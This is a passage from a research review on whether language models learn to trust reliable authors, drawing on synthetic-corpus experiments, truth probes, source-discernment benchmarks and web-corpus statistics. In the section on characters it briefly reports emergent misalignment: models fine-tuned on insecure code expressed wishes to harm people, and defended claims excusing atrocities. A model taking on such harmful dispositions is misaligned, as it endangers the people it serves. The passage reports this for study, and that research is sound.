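$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies in the corpus has a share of exactly 50%, however many errors are possible, so a share above 50% is evidence of a preference for the correct solution.

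| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats the wrong one in the corpus | Random errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, a much smaller preference than the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models' low shares don't show a preference for errors, because these models give a lot of probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest. On a second corpus, in which each problem appeared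 with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and above 50% at 12 million.

With one false rule, every model gave the true solution the higher probability in less than half of pairs (43.5% to 48.8%). The shares are below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. They come closer to 50% when Krestnikov compares only solutions of equal length. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which each name had a fixed replacement, such as "Japan" for "France". Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in 46–49% of pairs.

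In another experiment, one false rule did worse than the truth. It changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, and the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Coherent errors had more influence when they were in the majority. The smallest models preferred the coherent false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when it made up 80%. A majority helped random errors less. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1%, above its 20% frequency in the corpus.

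#### Errors that a model can predict

Some errors are neither random nor the product of one simple rule. Krestnikov created them by adding one of ten fixed offsets to the correct result of a multiplication, with the last digit of one number in the problem determining which offset to use. A model could learn this pattern and predict the wrong answer to a new problem. The test used larger models and problems that they hadn't seen in training:

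| How the corpus chooses the wrong solution | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The table gives the correct solution's share among solutions of equal length. Krestnikov measured this share against the same set of possible wrong solutions for both random and digit-based errors. The correct solution lost its advantage when the model could learn how the wrong solution was chosen for the corpus.

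At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had a 65.1% share when compared with the predictable error alone, so an overall share below 50% doesn't mean that the model preferred that error. Much of the remaining probability went to other wrong solutions, so the model may have been less confident in the correct one. The random and digit-based corpora also contained different problems, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of predictability. Models with 1.12 billion parameters or more had only two training runs per condition, and each run covered less than half of the corpus.

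The effect of random errors may also depend on the design of the model. All the models in the table use the recent Qwen3 design, but a similarly sized model based on the older GPT-2 gave the correct solution a share of only about 51%. Krestnikov makes no claims about models in commercial use.

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models filter out false systems more strongly when the systems have longer descriptions, and that competing false rules restore the preference for truth. Krestnikov withdraws both claims in the current version, although older abstracts still include them. The evidence came from pairwise tests. Adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's success in those tests from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at about 48%.

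The corpora have no authors, so a model can't learn that whoever expanded one bracket wrongly will probably do the same with the next. The experiments show which answers a model favors when it can compare patterns across problems but can't identify reliable authors.

### Checking a source against the rest of the corpus

None of the three designs shows how a model could identify a reliable source when the sources that contradict it make coherent errors. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows one way. The experiment fine-tuned an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements saying which famous person a made-up name stood for. One of two random character strings marked each statement's source. Elsewhere in the corpus, questions and answers about the made-up names agreed with one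 source and contradicted the other.

The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions about the new names. When they asked such questions, the model's answers followed one source's statements more closely than the other's, favoring the source that had agreed with the earlier answers. The difference was small but consistent.

The earlier questions and answers serve as checkable claims, so the model can identify the better source without outside labels. But "better" here means only that the source agrees with the rest of the corpus. If the answers had been false, the same training would have favored a source that agreed with them. The strings also marked the source of each statement, so the model didn't have to infer who wrote it. In a more direct test, which asked for the person behind a made-up name, the model did even better on statements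 marked with an unfamiliar third string than on those marked with the reliable source's string. The researchers couldn't explain this.

### The combination these experiments leave out

In a newer experiment without source markers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts whose errors were still independent. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. As in the earlier bridge example, the correct answer was usually the most probable because the errors were scattered. All the experts were equally accurate, so there was no reliable type to find. Abreu and colleagues warn that real nonexperts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

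Betz and Richardson, in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, also simulated a society of authors with explicit beliefs. They found that models trained on the resulting texts aggregate the authors' judgments. They offer this finding as an explanation of why language models contradict themselves.

| Study | How the model can tell who wrote a claim | False claims | Balance of true and false |
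|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | A name on every equation | Coherent | Two truthful and two untruthful agents in the first experiment |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | By inference from the first fact in a pair | Scattered | 99% true in the main runs |
| Krestnikov | There are no authors | Scattered or coherent | Equal in the main runs, up to 80% false in tests of one false rule |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | A string marking each source | Contradicted by other text in the corpus | Equal numbers from each source in the main runs |
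| Abreu and colleagues | No author markers | Scattered | Every expert equally accurate |

No study in the table combines unmarked authors, coherent falsehoods and unequal numbers of truthful and untruthful authors. A study could do so with unsigned documents that each make several claims, where 30% of authors follow the true rules and 70% share one false system.

Training would strongly favor a model that separates these authors. If each document belonged entirely to one type, knowing the type would reduce the model's loss on a disputed claim by $H_2(0.3)$, or about 0.88 bits. After one or two claims that only truthful authors make, a model that had learned the pattern should produce more of them. Krestnikov's results on frequency suggest that without such context, it would usually give the majority's false answer.

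If the two systems were equally easy to learn, a preference for the truthful minority would need another source, such as checkable claims that the minority gets right more often. An experimenter could add sums to some of the training documents, make the truthful authors better at arithmetic, and test whether the trained model, given only a few correct sums as a prompt, then gave the minority's answer to a disputed question. To check that the sums caused this, the experimenter could train another model on the same disputed claims but make the majority better at arithmetic.

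## What large pretrained models have learned about reliable authors

When a model is trained on web text instead of artificial text, researchers can only test how it behaves and what its activations contain. These tests can show that the model separates reliable writing from unreliable writing. They rarely show that it can identify which is reliable, because most of them use labels, for example to train a probe or to choose examples for fine-tuning. A useful check is to ask how the result would have changed if the researchers had swapped the labels.

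### Truthful answers on unrelated topics

Joshi and colleagues tested the first part of their persona hypothesis, that models infer a truthful or untruthful persona from context. They gave Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. GPT-judge, a language model fine-tuned to grade such answers, marked each of Alpaca's answers as truthful or not. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict that mark from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it began to answer.

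The best probe reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. The score rose as the probe's input covered more of the question. Probes on the instruction, which was the same every time, did no better than guessing. The best probe also beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone doesn't explain the result. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the question's style or a false assumption in it. For example, "Why do vaccines cause autism?" resembles text by people who believe they do, so a false answer is a likely continuation.

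In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the other 164. The training questions contained no facts that would help answer the test questions. The researchers also used 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions. As controls, they fine-tuned on two ordinary question-answering datasets.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful on TruthfulQA (GPT-judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human graders) | Truthful on other misconceptions (human graders) |
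|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The controls show that practice at answering questions wasn't enough to produce the gain. Fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, which suggests that the training drew on a distinction the model had already learned. But some of the gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the correct answer. On the other misconceptions, the improvement from 54.2% to 59.4% was well within the margin of error of about 10 points, but the drop to 30.7% exceeded it.

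This is good evidence of separation, because answers about one topic changed the model's answers about others. It isn't evidence of naming, because Alpaca moved towards truth or falsehood depending on which answers the researchers gave it, and swapping the labels in the probing experiment would have produced an equally accurate probe pointing the other way. The experiment fits the earlier calculation that a few labels are enough to choose between the types once they are separate.

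### Formal style and agreement with other text

Joshi and colleagues didn't identify the features that link truthful answers. Style is an obvious candidate, and Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Formality is Favored* using 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two biographies, which gave different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. The two biographies were written in different styles, with five wordings of each. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on both versions, then measured which version's facts it assigned higher probability to.

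The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and over the social media version in 60.7%. It favored neither newspapers nor scientific reports over the other. It favored correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons. When the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

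Since the people didn't exist, neither biography was true, so the preference must have come from something the model had learned about styles. Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text predict agreement with the rest of the corpus, and then favor new claims that have those features. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two sets of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one side or the other. When the two sets had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between their claims about people without these added biographies. As the balance shifted towards one set, the model increasingly favored that set's claims about those people.

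This also worked when every biography cited the same newspaper and only the volume number, above or below 1,000, showed which set a biography belonged to. It even worked on the original style preference for newspapers over novels, which disappeared when the supporting evidence was balanced and reversed when the evidence favored the novels by 9 to 1.

On this reading, the model applies a version of the majority assumption to sources. It favors the kind of source that usually agrees with most other text, and it does so even on questions that no other text addresses. This would be a form of naming without outside labels, and it would be correct as long as most of the other text was true. However, Li and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models, so they showed that agreement can create or reverse a preference, but not that the preference for newspapers arose this way during pretraining.

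Krasheninnikov and colleagues found similar evidence in their source-marking experiment, where models favored new claims from a source that had agreed with earlier answers. They call the effect *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training on some text changes how much the model learns from later text. Favoring one source did not help the model while it was learning the new statements, and the model predicted both sources' statements equally well.

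The effect was larger when a source's marker more reliably predicted whether its statements matched the answers, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. It disappeared unless the famous person's name came last in the statement. A model that can learn about a source only from sentences with a particular word order would miss much of the evidence in ordinary prose.

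In this experiment too, a source's statement about a name competed with several answers about the same person, so being useful for predicting other text was nearly the same as agreeing with most of it. Neither experiment included a reliable source that most of the corpus contradicted.

### Searching for truth without labels

One can also search a model's activations for a feature that behaves like truth, instead of watching which claims the model favors. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a consistency test can't single out truth, but their theorem left open what such a search would find in practice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on datasets where something other than truth was likely to stand out. The methods included consistency-based probes, probes along the direction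 in which a model's activations vary most, and prompts that reuse the model's own earlier answers as examples. The researchers also tested probes trained with labels on the easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution from two for a grade-school math problem in the GSM8K dataset. Canavan and colleagues gave one of the solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 when its tense was changed. The researchers suggest that the character's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature to the model.

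The results were worse on LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. When the prompt asked about stance, every method's answers followed stance. When it asked about correctness, all but one group of methods still gave answers that followed stance more closely than correctness. The researchers also asked whether news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset were sexually explicit. For every method but one, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

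Political stance is a plausible author type because people who share it make similar claims across many subjects, and it helps predict what they will write next. So most of the methods separated the LIAR statements by a distinction that matters in real text but had little to do with accuracy. Genre caused the same problem for latent class analysis.

Even when a probe separated true statements from false ones, Canavan and colleagues used labels to decide which end of its scale meant "true". They chose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. If a probe's AUROC is 0.2, reversing its scale gives 0.8. Computing AUROC requires knowing which statements are true. The researchers followed earlier practice and were measuring how well probes separate true from false, but the published accuracies depend partly on using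 labels to choose each probe's direction.

The prompting methods avoid that step by explicitly asking the model whether a statement is true. The model then relies on how people in its training data use the word "true". This doesn't resolve a dispute between two groups of authors, since each group calls its own claims true.

Labels from an easier task helped in one case. The researchers trained methods to recognize malicious computer commands, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on a smaller model. No other method exceeded 0.75.

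### Judging a source and acting on the judgment

When a prompt names the source of each claim, models don't have to infer who wrote it, and they show strong and similar preferences among sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different sources and found that they consistently preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. They also preferred more popular sources.

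Preferring newspapers to individuals is easier than telling reliable newspapers from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 news sites with reliability scores that combined several existing ratings. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of the sites gave a figure between one third and three times the true value, and asked again. They then calculated the rank correlation between the site's reliability and how much the model changed its answer. The correlation would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes.

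Across 13 models, including GPT-5, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far a model moved ranged from 0.019 to 0.06. Given the same question and the same distortion, a model moved further for the more reliable of two sites only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity had a slightly larger effect (overall correlation 0.07) than reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were no better at favoring reliable sites. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's claim made little difference.

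When models rated each site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the external scores, so they had moderately accurate information about which sites were reliable. Rating the site first raised the correlation between the changes and external reliability, but only to 0.089. The changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore misjudged many sites and also made limited use of their own judgments.

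A low correlation can be reasonable, because it makes sense for a model to ignore every site when it can already answer correctly. GPT-5 kept its initially correct answers 92% of the time. But this doesn't explain why popularity mattered more than reliability.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap between judging sources and using them. They gave models documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and labeled with matching web addresses. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. Every model could correctly say which sources were better when asked. The table shows how often three of them failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction:

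| Failure | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from fan fiction when no other source covers it | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Not giving *Britannica*'s figure when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Using the fan fiction's claim in a factual summary alongside *Britannica* | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

The models did best when a good source directly contradicted a bad one. With only a bad source, two of them almost always repeated its claims. The models also made more errors on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these, compared with an average of 20.3% for the artificial documents. The real articles had similar styles, so this fits Ahdritz and Kleiman's suggestion that models mainly learn to tell sources apart by style, because pretraining text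 usually comes without information about its origin. But the disputed facts in the real articles were invented details such as the color of someone's shirt, so style may not be the only difference between the two tests.

The models can rank outlets by reliability, which resembles naming, but their rankings could simply repeat what people write about *Britannica* and fan fiction. Web text contains many descriptions of outlets' reputations, and these models had also received further training with human guidance. If the reputations were wrong, a model that learned them would be wrong in the same way.

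A source's track record provides better evidence. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, along with the outcomes. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it, with increases of 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

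Five of the models also used this record to judge claims that nobody could check. When the better forecaster endorsed an explanation, such as that unhealthy goat pens caused a fever, these models gave it 18 to 30 points more credence. For explanations that blamed spirits, the difference was at most 6 points, partly because the models gave those explanations almost no credence to begin with. But when Guan asked the models to answer as residents of a village where spirits were taken to exist, the gap between the two kinds of explanation remained for four of the five. The outcomes in the prompt established which source was reliable, and the models then applied source consistency within limits. The study doesn't show whether models build up such records during pretraining, from scattered documents that don't list forecasts next to results.

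### Characters and their beliefs

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a broader explanation of the Alpaca results. It holds that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. Each training example should therefore make the language model more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. A character who rejects one misconception is probably careful about others, so training on true answers about one topic should make the model more truthful on other topics, and training on false answers should make it less truthful.

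The same reasoning covers stranger cases that Marks and colleagues describe. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if writing in the 19th century. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In another model with emergent misalignment, researchers identified an internal feature that promoted the bad behavior and was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

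If this account is right, the model distinguishes between types of author, and developers identify the truthful type through the training examples they choose. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the account explains what AI assistants do.

Models may be worse at recognizing a character from its behavior when they have only read a description of it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, including one called Albatross that always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4o was shown examples of a chatbot's replies, it could often name the one that always replied in German, but it struggled to name Albatross. The models were better at describing the behavior than at connecting it to the name.

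An author can write a character who is wrong without sharing the mistake. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They then used linear probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements to measure whether such claims moved towards the model's representation of true statements, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

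| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Model defends the claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a character's answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | +0.124 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The comparison is approximate because the first two rows concern beliefs of the character's era, while the shift in the third concerns claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. After training on examples of a character's answers, the model gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but the probe's readings hardly changed. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin withdrew the claim and wrote that physics was outside his field. Most role-play therefore seems to change what the model writes without much changing what it represents as true, though more intensive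 training can change both.

This suggests that the probes don't simply detect what the current character believes. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish false claims the character would accept from those it would reject, and its direction was nearly unrelated to the main probe's. But the researchers used labeled statements to determine which direction of the main probe was "true", and they caution that this probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

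### Style, agreement or truth?

Style influences which claims models favor, and not always sensibly. In another of Guan's experiments, models rated deliberately meaningless statements. When the statements used New Age wording, most models rated them as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, although people in 24 countries had done the opposite. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics, most models favored the scientist. A match between the speaker and the wording seems to have raised the ratings. But style can't explain why models learned to favor sources marked only by random strings or volume numbers.

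Agreement with other text explains those results, and it may also explain why popular news sites had more influence than reliable ones. It explains the TruthfulQA results less well if it means only counting answers to each question. Many questions have a popular wrong answer, and fine-tuning on true answers to other questions made Alpaca less likely to give it, so the model must have somehow connected correct answers across topics. That connection could still come from agreement if the model had learned that authors who match the rest of the corpus on undisputed facts also tend to reject misconceptions. Joshi and colleagues mention another possibility, that fact-checking sites label a small number of claims in the training data, which would give the model some examples of each type.

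The probe experiments are the best evidence that models represent something closer to truth, because one direction works across many subjects and mostly survives role-play. However, experts and most informed writers agree on the statements used to train such probes, so a feature for "what informed writers currently accept" would pass the same tests. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of acceptance has some influence on the probe's scores. The false beliefs of a character's era scored about 0.38 on the scale before role-play training, already more than a third of the way towards "true", and about 0.43 afterwards. The probe apparently scores a claim that many educated people once believed as less false than an ordinary falsehood.

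Truth and informed opinion differ only where informed writers are wrong. A researcher could train a model on text from before geologists accepted that continents move, then score that claim using a probe trained on undisputed facts. A high score would suggest that the model had combined the available evidence better than most authors had, while a low score would suggest that it had learned the consensus.

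There is also some evidence that models judge claims more directly than they judge authors. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured whether models changed their answers more when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. Larger and newer models did better on this test but were no better at using the reliability of sources. GPT-5 did best, with a correlation of 0.22. The researchers suggest that a model can check a claim by reasoning from what it already knows, while judging a source requires specific knowledge that training may not provide. If so, a model could become more accurate without getting better at identifying truthful authors.

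## Which of the assumptions web text meets

Whether a language model can learn which authors are reliable depends on its pretraining text. Some assumptions about this text are fairly easy to check, because researchers have counted copies and AI-written pages in very large samples of the web, but there is hardly any direct evidence about others.

### Which claims share an author

A model processes the sentences of a page together, so it can treat them as coming from one source. Linking different pages is harder. Most open training corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores each web page's address, but developers usually train on the text alone. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news, points out that reducing a corpus to plain text discards country codes, regional domains and the identity of the outlet.

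A single page can contain many claims. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) marked 118,732 mentions of events in 4,480 Wikipedia articles, or about 26 per article. Twenty-six independent observations of one habit would be enough to identify up to 13 author types, but the sentences of an article share a subject, and hardly anyone disputes most of the events. Ordinary pages probably contain fewer claims than encyclopedia articles. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust project found five or more usable facts on fewer than 6% of its pages, though its software recognized only simple facts such as nationalities.

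Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the effect of giving a model the source of each page. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) got the same average score on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

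They then varied what they put in front of the documents:

| Text in front of each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Only the ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as the real site names, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. Grouping by topic helped about as much as grouping by site, so the gain isn't evidence that the model learned which sites were accurate. The differences are also small, and each score comes from a single training run.

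Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or it may learn a better-organized representation of the corpus without learning anything about the quality of each group. In the second case, the model would separate the groups without naming the truthful one. The score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with domain names, but training an ordinary model on more text raised it to 37.8%.

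Domain names can also steer a model after training. On one test of common knowledge, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model had therefore learned to associate the two addresses with different kinds of text, but the difference could be in accuracy or just in whether the site contains quiz questions.

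Later work suggests that detailed groupings help more than quality labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that only fine-grained labels sped up training.

Even if developers kept every page's address, the addresses would identify sites, not authors. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, 0.2% of the domains supplied about 42% of the text, and sites of that size often have many authors. Small sites are more likely to have only one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorted sites by how prominently other sites link to them. The least prominent 99% held 70.5% of the pages, with a median of between 9 and 28 pages per site. They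 included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A reader could learn a lot about the breeder's habits from 20 pages, but probably nothing about whether to trust the breeder on an unrelated subject such as vaccines.

### Reliability across subjects

Source ratings are the obvious data for testing whether a site's reliability carries over from one subject to another. Several organizations rate news sites, but each set of ratings has its own biases, so Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite. They note that the different methods broadly agreed about the same sites, which suggests that the ratings measure something real, or at least that the raters share standards.

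But each site in these data has one score for all its subjects. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 140,000 statements on 21 subjects, from health to agriculture, and based each statement's score on a weighted average of three services' ratings of its source site. If a newspaper were excellent on sports and poor on health, its statements about both would start from the same score. A dataset built this way can't be used to test whether a site's reliability is stable across subjects, because that assumption is built into the scores. Testing it would require fact-checking the same sites' claims on several subjects and comparing the results.

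There is better evidence about language models, which now write part of the web. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions from ten areas of law. The models ranked in largely the same order in every area, so they did not specialize. Average accuracy varied only from 71% in procedural and administrative law to 81% in labor law. The test is coarse, with about 30 questions per area, and all ten areas belong to one field. The result supports trusting a model on tax law because it was right about contracts, but it is not evidence that the model can be trusted on medicine.

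### Do false claims cluster?

If false claims tend to appear in the same documents, a model can predict text better by tracking whether a document is reliable. The best-known evidence that they do is a count by Ravfogel and colleagues, who used it to motivate their experiments with paired facts. From 2,913 documents, they took 71,274 event mentions that human or automatic annotators had labeled as certain, and divided them into "certain-true" and "certain-false". About 2.1% were certain-false. If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between documents than chance would predict.

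However, an event is "certain-false" if the text makes clear that it didn't happen, so the label doesn't mean that the document made a false claim. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. Suppose an article reports that organizers canceled a march and that police arrested nobody. The march and the arrests are both certain-false events, even if everything in the article is true.

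One example in *MAVEN-FACT* concerns a 2014 bus bombing in the Philippines, which some people blamed on the bus company's refusal to pay protection money. *MAVEN-FACT* labels the event "pay" as something that probably didn't happen. The label records what the article implies about the payment, so it would be the same even if the article were entirely wrong.

The documents are also poorly suited to finding differences between truthful and untruthful authors, because they are Wikipedia articles, which follow shared editing standards. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but *MAVEN-FACT* labels the events in Wang and colleagues' collection, which comes from Wikipedia.

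The count therefore shows that some Wikipedia articles mention more events that didn't happen than others do. Subject matter could easily explain this, since an article about a failed coup will mention more such events than one about a hurricane, so the count is not evidence that false claims cluster. Even if the label did mark false claims, the clustering would be modest. One certain-false event raises the probability that another event in the same document is certain-false from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

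Ravfogel and colleagues also report indirect evidence from Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They prompted it to complete statements about which languages people speak, after either true or false sentences of the same kind. Two false sentences made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than true ones did. One would expect this if false claims had appeared together in the model's training text. But the model might also have continued a pattern in the prompt, where names came with the wrong languages, without having learned anything about real authors.

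It still seems likely that false claims cluster on the web, since conspiracy sites, for example, are created to publish particular sets of them. To measure how strongly they cluster, researchers would need documents that each had several claims checked against outside evidence.

### Copies and near-copies

Web text breaks the assumption of independent errors most obviously when sites publish the same words. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open language model cleaned 38.7 billion web documents. They first removed exact duplicates, which were 67% of the total. Of the remainder, 23% were near-duplicates, such as copies with a different header or footer. After the developers also removed repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left, a quarter of the original number.

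These figures overstate how much authors copy each other, because an archive that visits an unchanged page ten times stores it ten times. They also depend on the corpus and the method. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus built from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and other sources, in which exact duplicates made up only about 17% of the documents when the developers removed them.

Some repetition survives this cleaning. *CuraWeb* (2026) grouped documents by meaning after removing near-duplicates and found highly redundant clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents. Some of the documents were versions of the same page from different dates. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeated content often covers only part of a document, such as a quoted passage. If a thousand news sites write their own articles around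 the same false quotation, a filter that compares whole documents will keep them all.

Deduplication helps identify reliable authors by reducing a rumor repeated word for word on 10,000 sites to one copy or a few. But it also removes evidence about who copies whom, which the truth discovery methods use to discount dependent sources. The developers of the K2-V2 corpus kept one document from each near-duplicate cluster, preferring curated collections to web pages and recent documents to older ones. A model trained on the result can't learn that one site copied most of its articles from another.

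### Text written by language models

Language models create a newer form of dependence. Two sites can publish differently worded articles that share the same mistakes because the same model wrote both.

Estimates of how common AI-written text is on the web differ because researchers count different things. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of about 490,000 English pages that a detector flagged. Doležal and colleagues looked at new websites, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). The marketing firm Graphite looked at new articles, and its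 sample contained 55,400 English pages, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

| Text counted | Share generated or assisted by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
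| New websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Marginal Revolution |
| New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% | Graphite |

Graphite found that the share of new articles mainly written by AI had stayed near half for five quarters. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages was still rising, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Both can be true because the share of all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

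AI text is more common on obscure sites than on prominent ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages on the least prominent sites and 11.6% on the most prominent. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about one in ten .com pages and about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. Established publishers use it too. *SlopShape* (2026) cites earlier estimates of about 9% for new US newspaper articles and up to 24% for corporate press releases.

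These figures measure who wrote the words, and the share of claims that originate with language models could be much smaller than the share of pages. Visokay and colleagues count pages that a model only edited, so an article that a doctor wrote and a chatbot polished appears in the same total as unchecked chatbot output.

#### Different models make the same mistakes

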